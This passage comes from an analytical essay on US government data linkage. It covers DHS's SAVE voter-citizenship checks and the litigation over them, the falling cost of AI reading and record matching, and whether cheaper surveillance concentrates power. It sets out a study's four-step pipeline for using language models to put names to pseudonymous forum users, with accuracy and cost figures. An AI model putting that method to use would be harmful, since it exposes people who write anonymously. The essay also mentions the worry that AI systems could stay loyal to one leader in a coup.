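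4. If Social Security lists her as a citizen, the search ends. If it doesn't, and a DHS number is available, SAVE checks 16 more federal systems, according to Sauer, and an analyst looks at the case if those don't settle it.
5. The office sees the result. If SAVE has not confirmed that she is a citizen, DHS instructs the office to ask her for proof.

DHS then keeps a record of her case for ten years, as it does for every voter in the file, including those whose citizenship it confirmed in seconds. A state that submits its whole voter list therefore gives DHS a record of each voter, and the Social Security Administration fills in the missing digits of their Social Security numbers.

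Most of the new information goes to DHS, which before 2025 generally had no immigration record of a voter born in Ohio and no reason to create one. The government's lawyers stress that the state learns only whether DHS can confirm that someone is a citizen and whether the person has died, and that is roughly right.

### How often SAVE flags citizens

Social Security's citizenship data go out of date because people don't have to tell the agency when they naturalize. The agency warned that the data were accurate for its own programs but might not be current for other uses. One voter in the lawsuit tried unsuccessfully to correct her Social Security record before the November 2025 elections. Purpose limitation has a practical justification as well as a moral one, because an agency usually keeps its records only as accurate as its own work requires.

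Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes a Texas voter named Nel, who was born in South Africa and became an American citizen as a teenager. Texas ran its entire list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and identified 2,724 of them, about 0.015%, as potential noncitizens. Nel was among them and got a notice giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship or lose his registration.

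NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) cites the government's national count of 28,635 potential noncitizens among the 65 million voters checked in 26 states, or about one in 2,300. The count does not show how many of them were actually noncitizens.

The best evidence for that is a study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, which obtained detailed results from four jurisdictions. It found that 22% of the people SAVE flagged there were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026). *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports the center's conclusion that SAVE performs poorly as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen.

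If the same share held nationally, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens, or one voter in 10,000. This is only a rough estimate, since the four jurisdictions may not be typical. More than a fifth of the flags are wrong despite the low error rate, because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare. USCIS says the most common mistakes involve citizens born abroad who never got an official record of citizenship, and people who became citizens as children through a parent (Washington Times, 2026).

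Other figures are harder to use:

- Reporters for ProPublica and the Texas Tribune found at least 87 voters in 29 Texas counties whom SAVE had flagged in error, including all three of those flagged in Duval County. This is a minimum, because local officials suspected there were more.
- USCIS told Congress that its accuracy had slipped from 99% to 98%. The Washington Times notes that this measures only the manual checks that follow a flag, so it is not the error rate of the automated match.
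- Polk County, Florida, told PolitiFact that it had confirmed 69 flagged people as noncitizens and removed them, but could not say how many it had reviewed or how many were citizens.

None of these shows how many noncitizens SAVE missed.

Utah's experience supports using SAVE as a screen. According to Friedman and Orey, the state audited more than 2 million voter records in 2026 and identified 27 noncitizens and another 25 people who were probably noncitizens, few enough for a county clerk to investigate properly.

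In July 2026, DHS claimed to have found 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, nearly nine times as many as SAVE had flagged in 26 states. As of August, DHS had not disclosed its method, according to OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026).

A whistleblower then alleged that USCIS officers had a quota of 40 suspected voters a day, about 12 minutes each, and were pressured to enter law-enforcement records on people based on doubtful data. The Office of Senator Padilla (2026) released a letter setting out these allegations, which no court has tested. Longer investigations have produced little. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) reports that agents in Minnesota subpoenaed records on about 130 people and had referred one for prosecution by late March.

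### The lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, several of its state branches and EPIC sued in September 2025. That November, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to block the system while the case continued, because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. States kept checking their voter rolls, and Texas canceled the registrations of some League members who were citizens.

On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial and set aside the redesigned system. She held that it broke a Social Security Act rule protecting the confidentiality of Social Security numbers and related records that agencies hold under laws passed since October 1990. She also found that it broke the Privacy Act, because Social Security had collected citizenship data to establish who could work and who could receive benefits, and checking voters was not compatible with those purposes. She did not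 rule on the plaintiffs' claims under the computer-matching act of 1988.

Sauer argued for the government that the purpose of a Social Security number is to identify people, so using it to identify voters must be compatible with that purpose. As evidence, he listed tax returns, bank accounts, passports and driver's licenses, which all now use the number. Nearly all of those uses began decades after 1936. By this reasoning, each new use of the number makes the next one easier to justify.

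Sauer's argument about injury was stronger. He wrote that the old SAVE would have failed to confirm even more citizens, and that a system cannot injure people by working better. That may well be true for any single query. But states had put few voters through the old system, and a more accurate check can still fail to confirm more citizens in total if officials run it 65 million times.

DHS switched off the new features after the June ruling, but it had already promised four states that it would keep them. Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio had sued DHS before the redesign because the old SAVE could not process most of their queries. DHS settled with them in November 2025, while the League's case was under way, by agreeing to keep searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. In July 2026 a federal judge in Florida enforced that agreement, which restored the features for those four states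 but not for others.

On September 4, the D.C. Circuit voted 2 to 1 against suspending Sooknanan's ruling. The government had raised its main arguments about the Social Security Act only after losing, and the majority would not excuse the delay. It also rejected the argument that the duty to answer citizenship inquiries overrides confidentiality. In the same 1996 law, Congress had expressly allowed Social Security to match names and numbers to check employees' right to work, and had restricted how agencies could use the results. The majority saw little reason to think Congress had silently authorized a similar exchange for all other purposes.

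Three weeks later the Supreme Court granted the stay. The vote was 6 to 3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*.

### Who is doing the prohibiting?

In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court accepted that the plaintiffs probably had standing, because a Louisiana member with an outdated Social Security record would probably have to prove her citizenship. The majority thought the plaintiffs would still lose because of section 1373 of the immigration code, a 1996 provision.

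Sections 1373(a) and 1373(b) each contain a notwithstanding clause, which makes them prevail over conflicting laws. Under section 1373(a), no government entity or official may "prohibit, or in any way restrict" another from exchanging information with DHS "regarding the citizenship or immigration status" of any individual. Section 1373(b) places much the same ban on any "person or agency", though it mentions only immigration status. Section 1373(c), which contains the duty to answer inquiries, has no such clause.

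The majority reasoned that if nobody may interfere with sending this information to DHS, Congress must have authorized DHS to request and receive it. Otherwise, a Social Security official would violate the Social Security Act by sending DHS a citizenship code and section 1373 by withholding it. The majority thought Congress probably had not intended that conflict.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the official is not stuck, because section 1373 restrains only entities, officials, persons and agencies. When Congress makes a record confidential, the prohibition comes from the statute and not from the official who obeys it. On her reading, section 1373 would still stop a mayor from ordering city staff not to talk to immigration officers, but it would not override confidentiality rules set by Congress. The majority called the distinction "illusory"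 because a law operates only when somebody invokes it, so an official who cites a statute to refuse a request is restricting the exchange.

Jackson's reading fits the statute's list of who may not prohibit information sharing, which does not include Congress or its laws. The majority's reading gives more effect to the opening words, "Notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law", which would override less if every federal confidentiality statute survived. The D.C. Circuit's point about employment checks counts against the majority, since Congress would hardly have needed to authorize one exchange in such detail if it had just authorized them all. But as Sauer complained, the D.C. Circuit had discussed only the duty to answer inquiries, not the two clauses on which the Supreme Court relied.

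The stay lets the system run while the appeal continues. The justices decided that they were likely to reverse Sooknanan, but they could still reach a different conclusion after full argument. Lower courts may not wait for that decision, however, as the case about DOGE and Social Security showed.

### How far the reasoning would reach

If the majority's reading became the rule, any federal agency that records citizenship or immigration status could send it to DHS, regardless of the Privacy Act or the Social Security Act. Taken literally, "any other provision" would also include section 6103 and the laws that keep census answers confidential, though the Court mentioned neither. A confidentiality law passed after 1996 would be more likely to still apply, because Congress can always narrow an earlier law.

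The reasoning would apply only to information about citizenship, so the usual limits would still protect a person's diagnoses, wages and bank balances. The reasoning also would not let a state cancel a registration merely because SAVE failed to confirm someone's citizenship. DHS's standard agreement requires states to seek further verification and to give voters notice and a chance to respond before removing them.

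Addresses are the difficult case, because an address is not an immigration status in any ordinary sense. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states read the same phrase as referring to a person's legal classification. That case concerned a California law that limited the information, including home addresses, that local police could share with immigration officers. But Sauer argued that the word "regarding" broadens the phrase to cover matters that relate to status. The Supreme Court didn't rule on that argument, although it did revive a system that sends DHS full Social Security numbers and dates of birth, which are not statuses either.

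One sensible distinction is that DHS needs a name and a birth date to know whose citizenship it is confirming, but needs an address mainly to find the person. Congress has also referred to location separately when it wanted to, as in the immigration law the government used to get Medicaid addresses. If courts decided that an address is information "regarding" status, the government could use section 1373 to challenge the injunction on tax addresses, and the detailed conditions in section 6103 might no longer protect those addresses.

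### The November elections and the citizenship lists

The stay came 39 days before the November 3, 2026 elections. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, so it was too late for lawful mass removals unless courts accepted the administration's argument that the ban doesn't cover noncitizens. The majority noted that officials could still make individual inquiries, but it is unclear how often they did.

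Most observers expected little immediate effect. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found five weeks before the vote that the search for noncitizens had not produced purges large enough to matter. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, thought the revived system might even improve the rolls slightly. The 90-day ban partly explains that calm, and it expired with the election. By October, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up to use SAVE for voter registration or list maintenance.

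A further expansion is under way. Under Executive Order 14399, issued in 2026, DHS must compile a "State Citizenship List" for each state, naming its resident citizens who will be over 18 at the next federal election. A court in Massachusetts blocked parts of the order for the states that had sued, but the Supreme Court suspended that injunction too on August 24. In *Trump v. California* (2026), it reasoned that the states probably could not sue, partly because they do not have to use the lists.

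In 1986 an official could ask SAVE about one applicant for a benefit. A citizenship list would cover every adult citizen in a state, whether or not anyone had asked about them. The duty to answer inquiries would be weak authority for such a list, since a list that DHS sends on its own initiative does not answer an inquiry. DHS would also need a source of current addresses to determine which state each person lives in, because Social Security's reply to a SAVE query gives only where the person was born.

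## What AI changes in the cost of linking and reading records

In the late 1970s, reporters asked the FBI for its criminal records on the Medico brothers, whose family company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the bureau released the files of the brothers who had died but withheld the rap sheet of Charles Medico, the last one living. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison, most of which are on public record somewhere.

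In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FBI, holding that Medico still had a privacy interest because of the "practical obscurity" of the original records. A diligent reporter might have found them by visiting courthouses and police stations around the country, but the Court thought that was very different from reading "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information".

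The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the ruling a "strikingly broad victory for the Government". The ruling kept the summary from the press but did not limit what the FBI could compile, and the bureau already had such summaries on millions of people. Practical obscurity has protected people from the state mostly because records were expensive to compile, rather than because of a legal right, so that protection shrinks as the expense falls.

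### The price of following one person

Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so police did it only in unusually important cases.

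Alito gave no figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) does, starting from a federal agent who costs $50 an hour. The figures for cars and phones below come from Gizmodo's summary of the study, *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone*. The last column multiplies each hourly rate by the 672 hours in 28 days.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost of 28 days |
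|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, working covertly | $250 | $168,000 |
| Covert pursuit by car | Up to $275 | Up to $184,800 |
| Tracking a cell phone | As little as $0.04 | About $27 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb for courts. A new way of tracking people would violate an expectation of privacy if it cost a tenth as much as the old one or less, and police would then have to meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements. In *Carpenter*, the 2018 case on phone records, the Supreme Court remarked on how cheap phone tracking was but did not adopt a numerical threshold. The German Constitutional Court came closer to the idea in 2023, when it treated automated analysis as an intrusion in itself.

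The study's figures cover the cost of collecting location data but not of reviewing it. A month of one phone's locations might cost $27 to collect, but somebody still had to work out from them where the person slept, worshipped or saw a doctor. Once collection became cheap, much of the practical obscurity that remained came from the time needed for review.

### Which kinds of work get cheaper

An agency that wants to use linked records has to align the files' formats, decide which entries belong to the same person, read any free text, query the linked records and follow up on leads. Language models, which are AI systems trained to read and write text, reduce the costs of these steps by very different amounts.

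Aligning formats takes about the same work whether a file covers a thousand people or 10 million. A model can save programmers time by writing the conversion code and suggesting that "DOB" in one file is "birth_dt" in another. But two columns may both be labelled "income" when one covers a fortnight and the other a year. Robodebt went wrong over a difference of this kind, which its officials knew about.

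Matching structured records was cheap already. The weights for names, birth dates and postcodes take little computing, and Splink's documentation says the software can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute. A language model would be a wasteful substitute. Comparing every record in one file of a million with every record in another means a trillion pairs. At 200 tokens a pair and $1 per million tokens, that would cost $200 million. (A *token* is a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token.)

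Models are more useful for the doubtful pairs that remain after ordinary software has narrowed down the possible matches. Ralph Peeters, Aaron Steiner and Christian Bizer, in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2025), found that the best models needed few or no training examples to perform about as well as older systems trained on thousands. Their test records described products and publications, so the result may not apply fully to people, whose names and addresses can change.

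AI saves the most work on free text, such as caseworkers' notes, police reports and letters, which contain facts that nobody entered in a separate field. If a housing officer once wrote that a tenant's boyfriend "stays over most nights", a keyword search for "cohabiting" would miss the note, but a model asked to find undeclared partners would probably catch it, along with similar remarks in millions of other files. Until recently, an agency could hold such a note for decades without anyone rereading it.

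Models also let officials ask questions in ordinary language instead of waiting for a specialist to write a database query. This saves less money than automated reading does, but it lets more people search the records.

AI reduces the work of following up a lead only where that work is paperwork. For example, a model can draft a request for the address on someone's tax records, but it can't visit the address.

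### Putting names to anonymous writing

The best recent measurements of AI linkage concern people who wrote under pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

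The agent correctly named 226 of them, so its *recall*, the share of people it found, was 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so its *precision*, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers think a human investigator could have picked up the same clues but might have needed hours.

The researchers also ran the same agent on transcripts of interviews with scientists, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine and given two wrong answers. These scientists really were pseudonymous, so the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

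A second experiment went the other way, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system worked in four steps:

1. A model summarized what each account revealed about its owner.
2. Software turned the summaries into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar people had similar numbers, and picked the 100 closest accounts.
3. One model chose the likeliest of the 100, and a stronger model checked the choice.
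4. The stronger model stated its confidence, and the researchers discarded answers below a cut-off.

Raising the cut-off makes the answers more reliable but finds fewer people.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, comparing listed attributes such as employer and city | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity search, then models that reason about the candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

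The reasoning steps account for most of the gain at high precision, and an agency needs high precision if it means to act on the answer. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, the model that did the checking, with stronger ones.

Matching gets harder as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues measured recall of 68% among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45% for a million and 27% for 100 million, though the last figure is far beyond the sizes they tested. Matching gets easier with more text. When they split each film fan's Reddit posts into two accounts and tried to rejoin them, recall at 90% precision was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten.

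The test accounts were also easier to identify than most. People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying very hard to hide. And every person in the experiment had an account to find, while an agency often won't know whether the person it wants is in the file.

Suppose the system searches for 10,000 people, only 1,000 of whom are there, and guesses wrongly as often for the absent people as for the others. At the 90% setting, with recall of about 55%, it would name roughly 550 people correctly and 610 wrongly, so precision would fall to about 47%. At the 99% setting, it would name about 450 correctly and 46 wrongly, and precision would still be about 91%. A cautious agency could therefore make good use of the system at the 99% setting, but it would accuse many of the wrong people if it acted on matches from the 90% setting without checking them.

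Most government files already include a name or number, so this ability adds little when matching tax and benefit records. It matters more for anonymous complaints, tips and posts, because an agency could link what people say in private or under a pseudonym to the files the state holds under their names.

### What it costs to read 10 million files

Suppose an agency has 20,000 tokens of text on each of 10 million people, or 200 billion tokens in all. Each person's file is about 15,000 words, which a fast reader might finish in an hour. In October 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5, a capable small model, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices, having the model read every file once would cost $200,000, and having it write a 400-token note on each person would add $20,000.

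If analysts spent an hour on each of 10 million people, at $50 an hour, the work would cost $500 million and occupy about 5,000 of them for a year.

| Way of covering 10 million people | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Small model reads the file once | $0.02 | $200,000 |
| Model at ten times the price reads it once | $0.20 | $2 million |
| AI agent searches for more, at Lermen and colleagues' cost | $1 to $4 | $10 million to $40 million |
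| Analyst spends an hour | $50 | $500 million |

Reading by machine is therefore about 2,500 times cheaper than reading by hand, but having an agent search for more records is only about 12 to 50 times cheaper. Even the smaller saving exceeds Bankston and Soltani's tenfold threshold. Few agencies would ever have spent the $500 million, so without the cheaper method they often would not have searched at all.

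The sum assumes that the agency already has the files in a form the model can read, and has legal authority to use them this way. It also leaves out security, engineers and errors. If the model misread one file in 200, it would be wrong about 50,000 people.

Follow-up soon costs more than reading. If the model flags 1% of the 10 million and an analyst spends two hours checking each flag, the checking costs $10 million. If two officers then spend four hours on each of the 100,000 people flagged, that adds $40 million. Reading would be less than 0.5% of the total, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing, and agencies would still have a motive to skimp on checking.

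### What ICE uses

ICE has used Palantir's software for more than a decade, much of it to manage investigators' cases. In April 2025, ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a new system, ImmigrationOS. According to the contract, the system was to help ICE choose whom to arrest, track people leaving the country and manage cases from identification to deportation.

In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, based on a user guide. ELITE puts possible targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. Its sources include addresses from HHS, the department that holds the federal Medicaid records. That month, DHS published an inventory of its AI uses. It listed a Palantir service that uses a language model to summarize tips from the public and translate those not written in English.

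Only the service for tips clearly depends on recent advances in AI. Putting addresses on a map and assembling a file from several databases are ordinary database work, and a program could score an address by counting how many recent sources agree on it. The IRS's search for 1.28 million people and SAVE's check of 65 million voters were conventional matches on names, numbers and dates. Most of the growth in ICE's reach in these two years came from access to more files.

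Record-linking software and language models work well together, though. A database that already shows a person's records on one screen also puts them in one place for a language model to read. Once an agency has paid to link the records, adding a model to read them is cheap and may not require a new data-sharing agreement.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, a dispute over whether AI companies would let the government do such reading became public. In January the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work, but it refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

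The surveillance dispute was largely about data that agencies can buy. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to let the NSA use its models on material collected under foreign-intelligence law. The company would not agree to the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans and wanted a contract term ruling it out, which the Pentagon refused. The term would have covered location, web-browsing and financial data from brokers, Axios reported in *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*.

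On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He wrote that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. His argument is about practical obscurity, since each purchase of data was already lawful and AI changes what a buyer can do with the data.

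The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". That does not answer Amodei's point, because buying bulk data and analyzing it may be legal. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* also quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who wrote that control over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Blanche's argument is stronger, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a military that depends on a supplier's judgment during a war has a real problem.

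Outside observers divided along similar lines. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who thought existing policy was adequate and the quarrel was more about personalities and politics. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought neither the Pentagon nor a company should write the rules. Some privacy advocates noticed a gap in Anthropic's position. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, called it ironic that the company apparently accepted the analysis of Section 702 data, which include Americans' messages.

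On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation that can exclude a company from defense contracts. Around the same time OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that accepted use for "all lawful purposes". The agreement's first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' *private* information and did not cover commercial data.

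After criticism, OpenAI announced new contract wording on March 2. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the ban also covers buying or using commercially acquired personal data. The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use it. OpenAI also says that the department can use the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs safety systems and can use them to check for violations, and that the contract holds the department to the laws in force at signing, even if they later change.

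On paper, these terms cover most of what Anthropic had asked for on commercial data. But a critic at Tech Policy Press thought the words "intentionally" and, in the next clause, "deliberate" could drastically weaken the promise. For example, analysts looking for spies might buy the locations of every phone near a foreign consulate in Houston. Most of the phones would belong to Americans, but the analysts could say that they were not deliberately monitoring any of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that a later dispute with the Pentagon over what is legal was possible, and that it worried him.

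Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticizing it. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law treats "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

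On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. Neither lawsuit will settle whether agencies may use AI to analyze bulk data on Americans, because the courts are deciding how the government may treat a supplier that refuses. An agency could still use another company's model or one it runs itself.

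### Data, institutions and follow-up

There is a serious argument that the quality of the models matters less than all this suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, writing about AI in general, expect it to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on its capabilities.

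The history of government records gives this view a lot of support. A better model would not have fixed Social Security's outdated citizenship data, because nobody had reported the changes. Fusion centers had plenty of analysts but produced little about terrorism. ICE obtained 1.28 million names for its list but got fewer than 50,000 addresses, partly because its file was messy. Police in Hamburg had the legal power to run automated analysis but never used it.

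In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six surveillance and policing systems in countries from the United States to China. They found that many of the features that let such systems serve authoritarian ends had little to do with the models. Governments repurposed administrative data for policing and political punishment, the law had gaps, and the people who were supposed to supervise the software often didn't. Sania, Ziosi and Barez still think AI makes these practices cheaper and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

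Their findings weaken the claim that better models will by themselves give a state much greater reach. They are less reassuring about what happens when institutions that could slow this expansion choose not to. Robodebt was able to multiply the number of investigations by about 50 using simple division because officials had removed the staff who checked the results. Cheap AI reading lets officials take the same shortcut with work that used to need judgment, such as deciding what a caseworker's note implies.

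The need to follow up on leads limits some agencies more than others, depending on what they want to do to people. To arrest someone, ICE has to find them and send officers, so the number of officers caps the number of arrests no matter how many leads the software produces. A benefits office or an election office can act by sending a letter for about the price of a stamp, as Texas did when it sent a notice to Nel, the voter whom SAVE wrongly flagged.

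## Whether cheaper surveillance concentrates power

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and roughly twice as many informants in a country of 16 million. It needed so many because people had to do the listening, following and filing. The argument that AI could help a few people dominate a society starts from this need for staff:

1. Rulers have needed many people to watch and coerce a population.
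2. Some of those people can refuse, stall or tell the public.
3. AI can replace part of their work.
4. Linked records let the few who remain find opponents and put pressure on them selectively.
5. A check on rulers therefore weakens, and power concentration becomes easier.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that autocracies are limited because they need humans to carry out orders, and people often balk at cruelty. Democracies have safeguards against turning their security services on their own citizens, but he thinks governments could get around these safeguards because AI tools "require so few people to operate". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Someone seizing power has usually needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and the three writers worry that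 future AI systems could do that work and stay loyal to one leader.

The law professor Daniel Solove is more concerned with the records. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Daniel Solove on Privacy, Technology, and the Rule of Law*, that "having personal data is having power over" the people it describes, because officials can use it to blackmail, manipulate or prosecute them. In *Privacy in Authoritarian Times*, Solove (2026) argues that this is already happening to critics in the United States. He also argues that limits on government will not be enough unless the law restrains the companies that collect the data.

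An improper project is much harder to keep secret when many people work on it. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The first two rows below use the number of clerks in Eustat's example before and after computers made most of the matches.

| People who must take part | Chance that at least one exposes the project |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 10 | 1% |

A ruler would also choose the ten for their loyalty, which lowers the risk further. But a person with access to everything can leak far more than a clerk could, as the contractor Edward Snowden did at the NSA in 2013.

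One person can expose a project by leaking, but refusing to work on it stops it only if nobody else will do the job.

### Officials who refused

In September 1972 John Dean, the White House counsel, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in a safe. Congressional staff later found no evidence that the IRS had audited people because they were on the list.

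The refusals of 2025 went differently. Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, left in February after resisting DOGE's demands for records. The administration replaced her with Leland Dudek, a mid-level official whom the agency had put on leave for helping DOGE, and DOGE's team soon got access. *The Washington Post* reported that the acting IRS commissioner, Doug O'Donnell, rejected a DHS request for the addresses of about 700,000 people. He retired at the end of February. His successor, Melanie Krause, resigned in April over the agreement with DHS, and ICE received the 47,289 addresses in August.

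None of these departures stopped the transfer of records. At Social Security, the resistance delayed it by a few weeks at most. The tax addresses took about six months longer to reach ICE, though much of that time may have gone into drafting the agreement and building the search.

Walters had advantages that King lacked. His superior backed him, and the White House could not defend its request in public. Auditing hundreds of people would also have taken many revenue agents, any of whom might have talked. In 2025 the president ordered the access openly, and King's successor only had to approve it. Computerized records therefore made her refusal easier to overcome, even without advanced AI.

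The officials who left were more useful as witnesses. Tiffany Flick, King's acting chief of staff, retired when King did and gave a sworn account of the standoff, which Judge Hollander drew on when she blocked the access. Charles Borges resigned days after making his complaint about the copying of the Social Security database. But testimony changes the outcome only if someone acts on it, and the Supreme Court suspended Hollander's injunction.

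At the IRS, officials' insistence on proper procedure may have mattered more. The agreement repeated the conditions in section 6103, and the appeals court later held the IRS to them. It is unclear how much of that wording came from the objectors.

### Xinjiang: linked records without legal limits

Police in Xinjiang, in western China, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records on the region's people and flags some of them for investigation. The main targets are Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, about 13 million people. Human Rights Watch (2019) learned how the system works by reverse-engineering the phone app officials use to connect to it.

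According to Sania and colleagues, the platform draws on medical records, electricity use, phone locations, private messages and a database of second-hand cars. Using too much electricity or avoiding the neighbors can prompt a visit from an officer, who questions the person and enters the answers in the app, along with details such as donations to a mosque. Human Rights Watch found that officials detained some of the people the platform flagged and sent them to political education camps.

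In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and criminally detained another 706, or about two-thirds in all. That share shows only how often officials acted on a flag, because the people detained had no real chance to contest it. It is not comparable to confirming two-thirds of the hits in a benefit match, which would be a good result. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees and concluded that the program selected people arbitrarily.

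Sania and colleagues report that the cameras used advanced image recognition, but that the software used simple rules, rather than machine learning, to choose whom to detain. Better predictions might have spared some people, but nobody had to show that a prediction was right before locking someone up.

The system also needed many people. EFF, commenting on the app, pointed to "a massive amount of manual labor", mostly to turn what officials saw into data. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 advertisements for security jobs in Xinjiang in the year starting in August 2016. The government also sent more than a million officials to stay in people's homes. Linking the records created more work, because each flag led to a visit and each visit produced more data to enter.

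This counts against the idea that linked records alone let a ruler do without officials. A language model can now do some of the work, such as transcribing an interview and filling in a form. But nobody has automated the visits, the guarding of the camps or the arrests.

Xinjiang also provides some of the best evidence that officials can be a check on power. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported, based on leaked Communist Party documents, that Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in southern Xinjiang, had ordered the release of more than 7,000 detainees. The party removed and prosecuted him. In 2017 it had opened more than 12,000 investigations into members in the region for failings in its campaign against separatism. Wang's defiance freed more people than King's resistance protected, probably because he controlled the camps in his county, while King could only withhold access until someone replaced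 her. The number of investigations suggests that the party did not trust its officials to carry out the campaign.

### AI surveillance and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring AI's effect on political control. It compared 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police contracts for facial recognition. One contract, for a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that covered at least 30 million people, close to the province's entire population.

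Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Places with more unrest may differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at unrest caused by the weather, which police purchases can't influence. The effect was, if anything, larger.

The researchers then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages protest had less effect on unrest where police had already bought more AI. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect, so greater wealth or modernity is unlikely to explain why some places were calmer.

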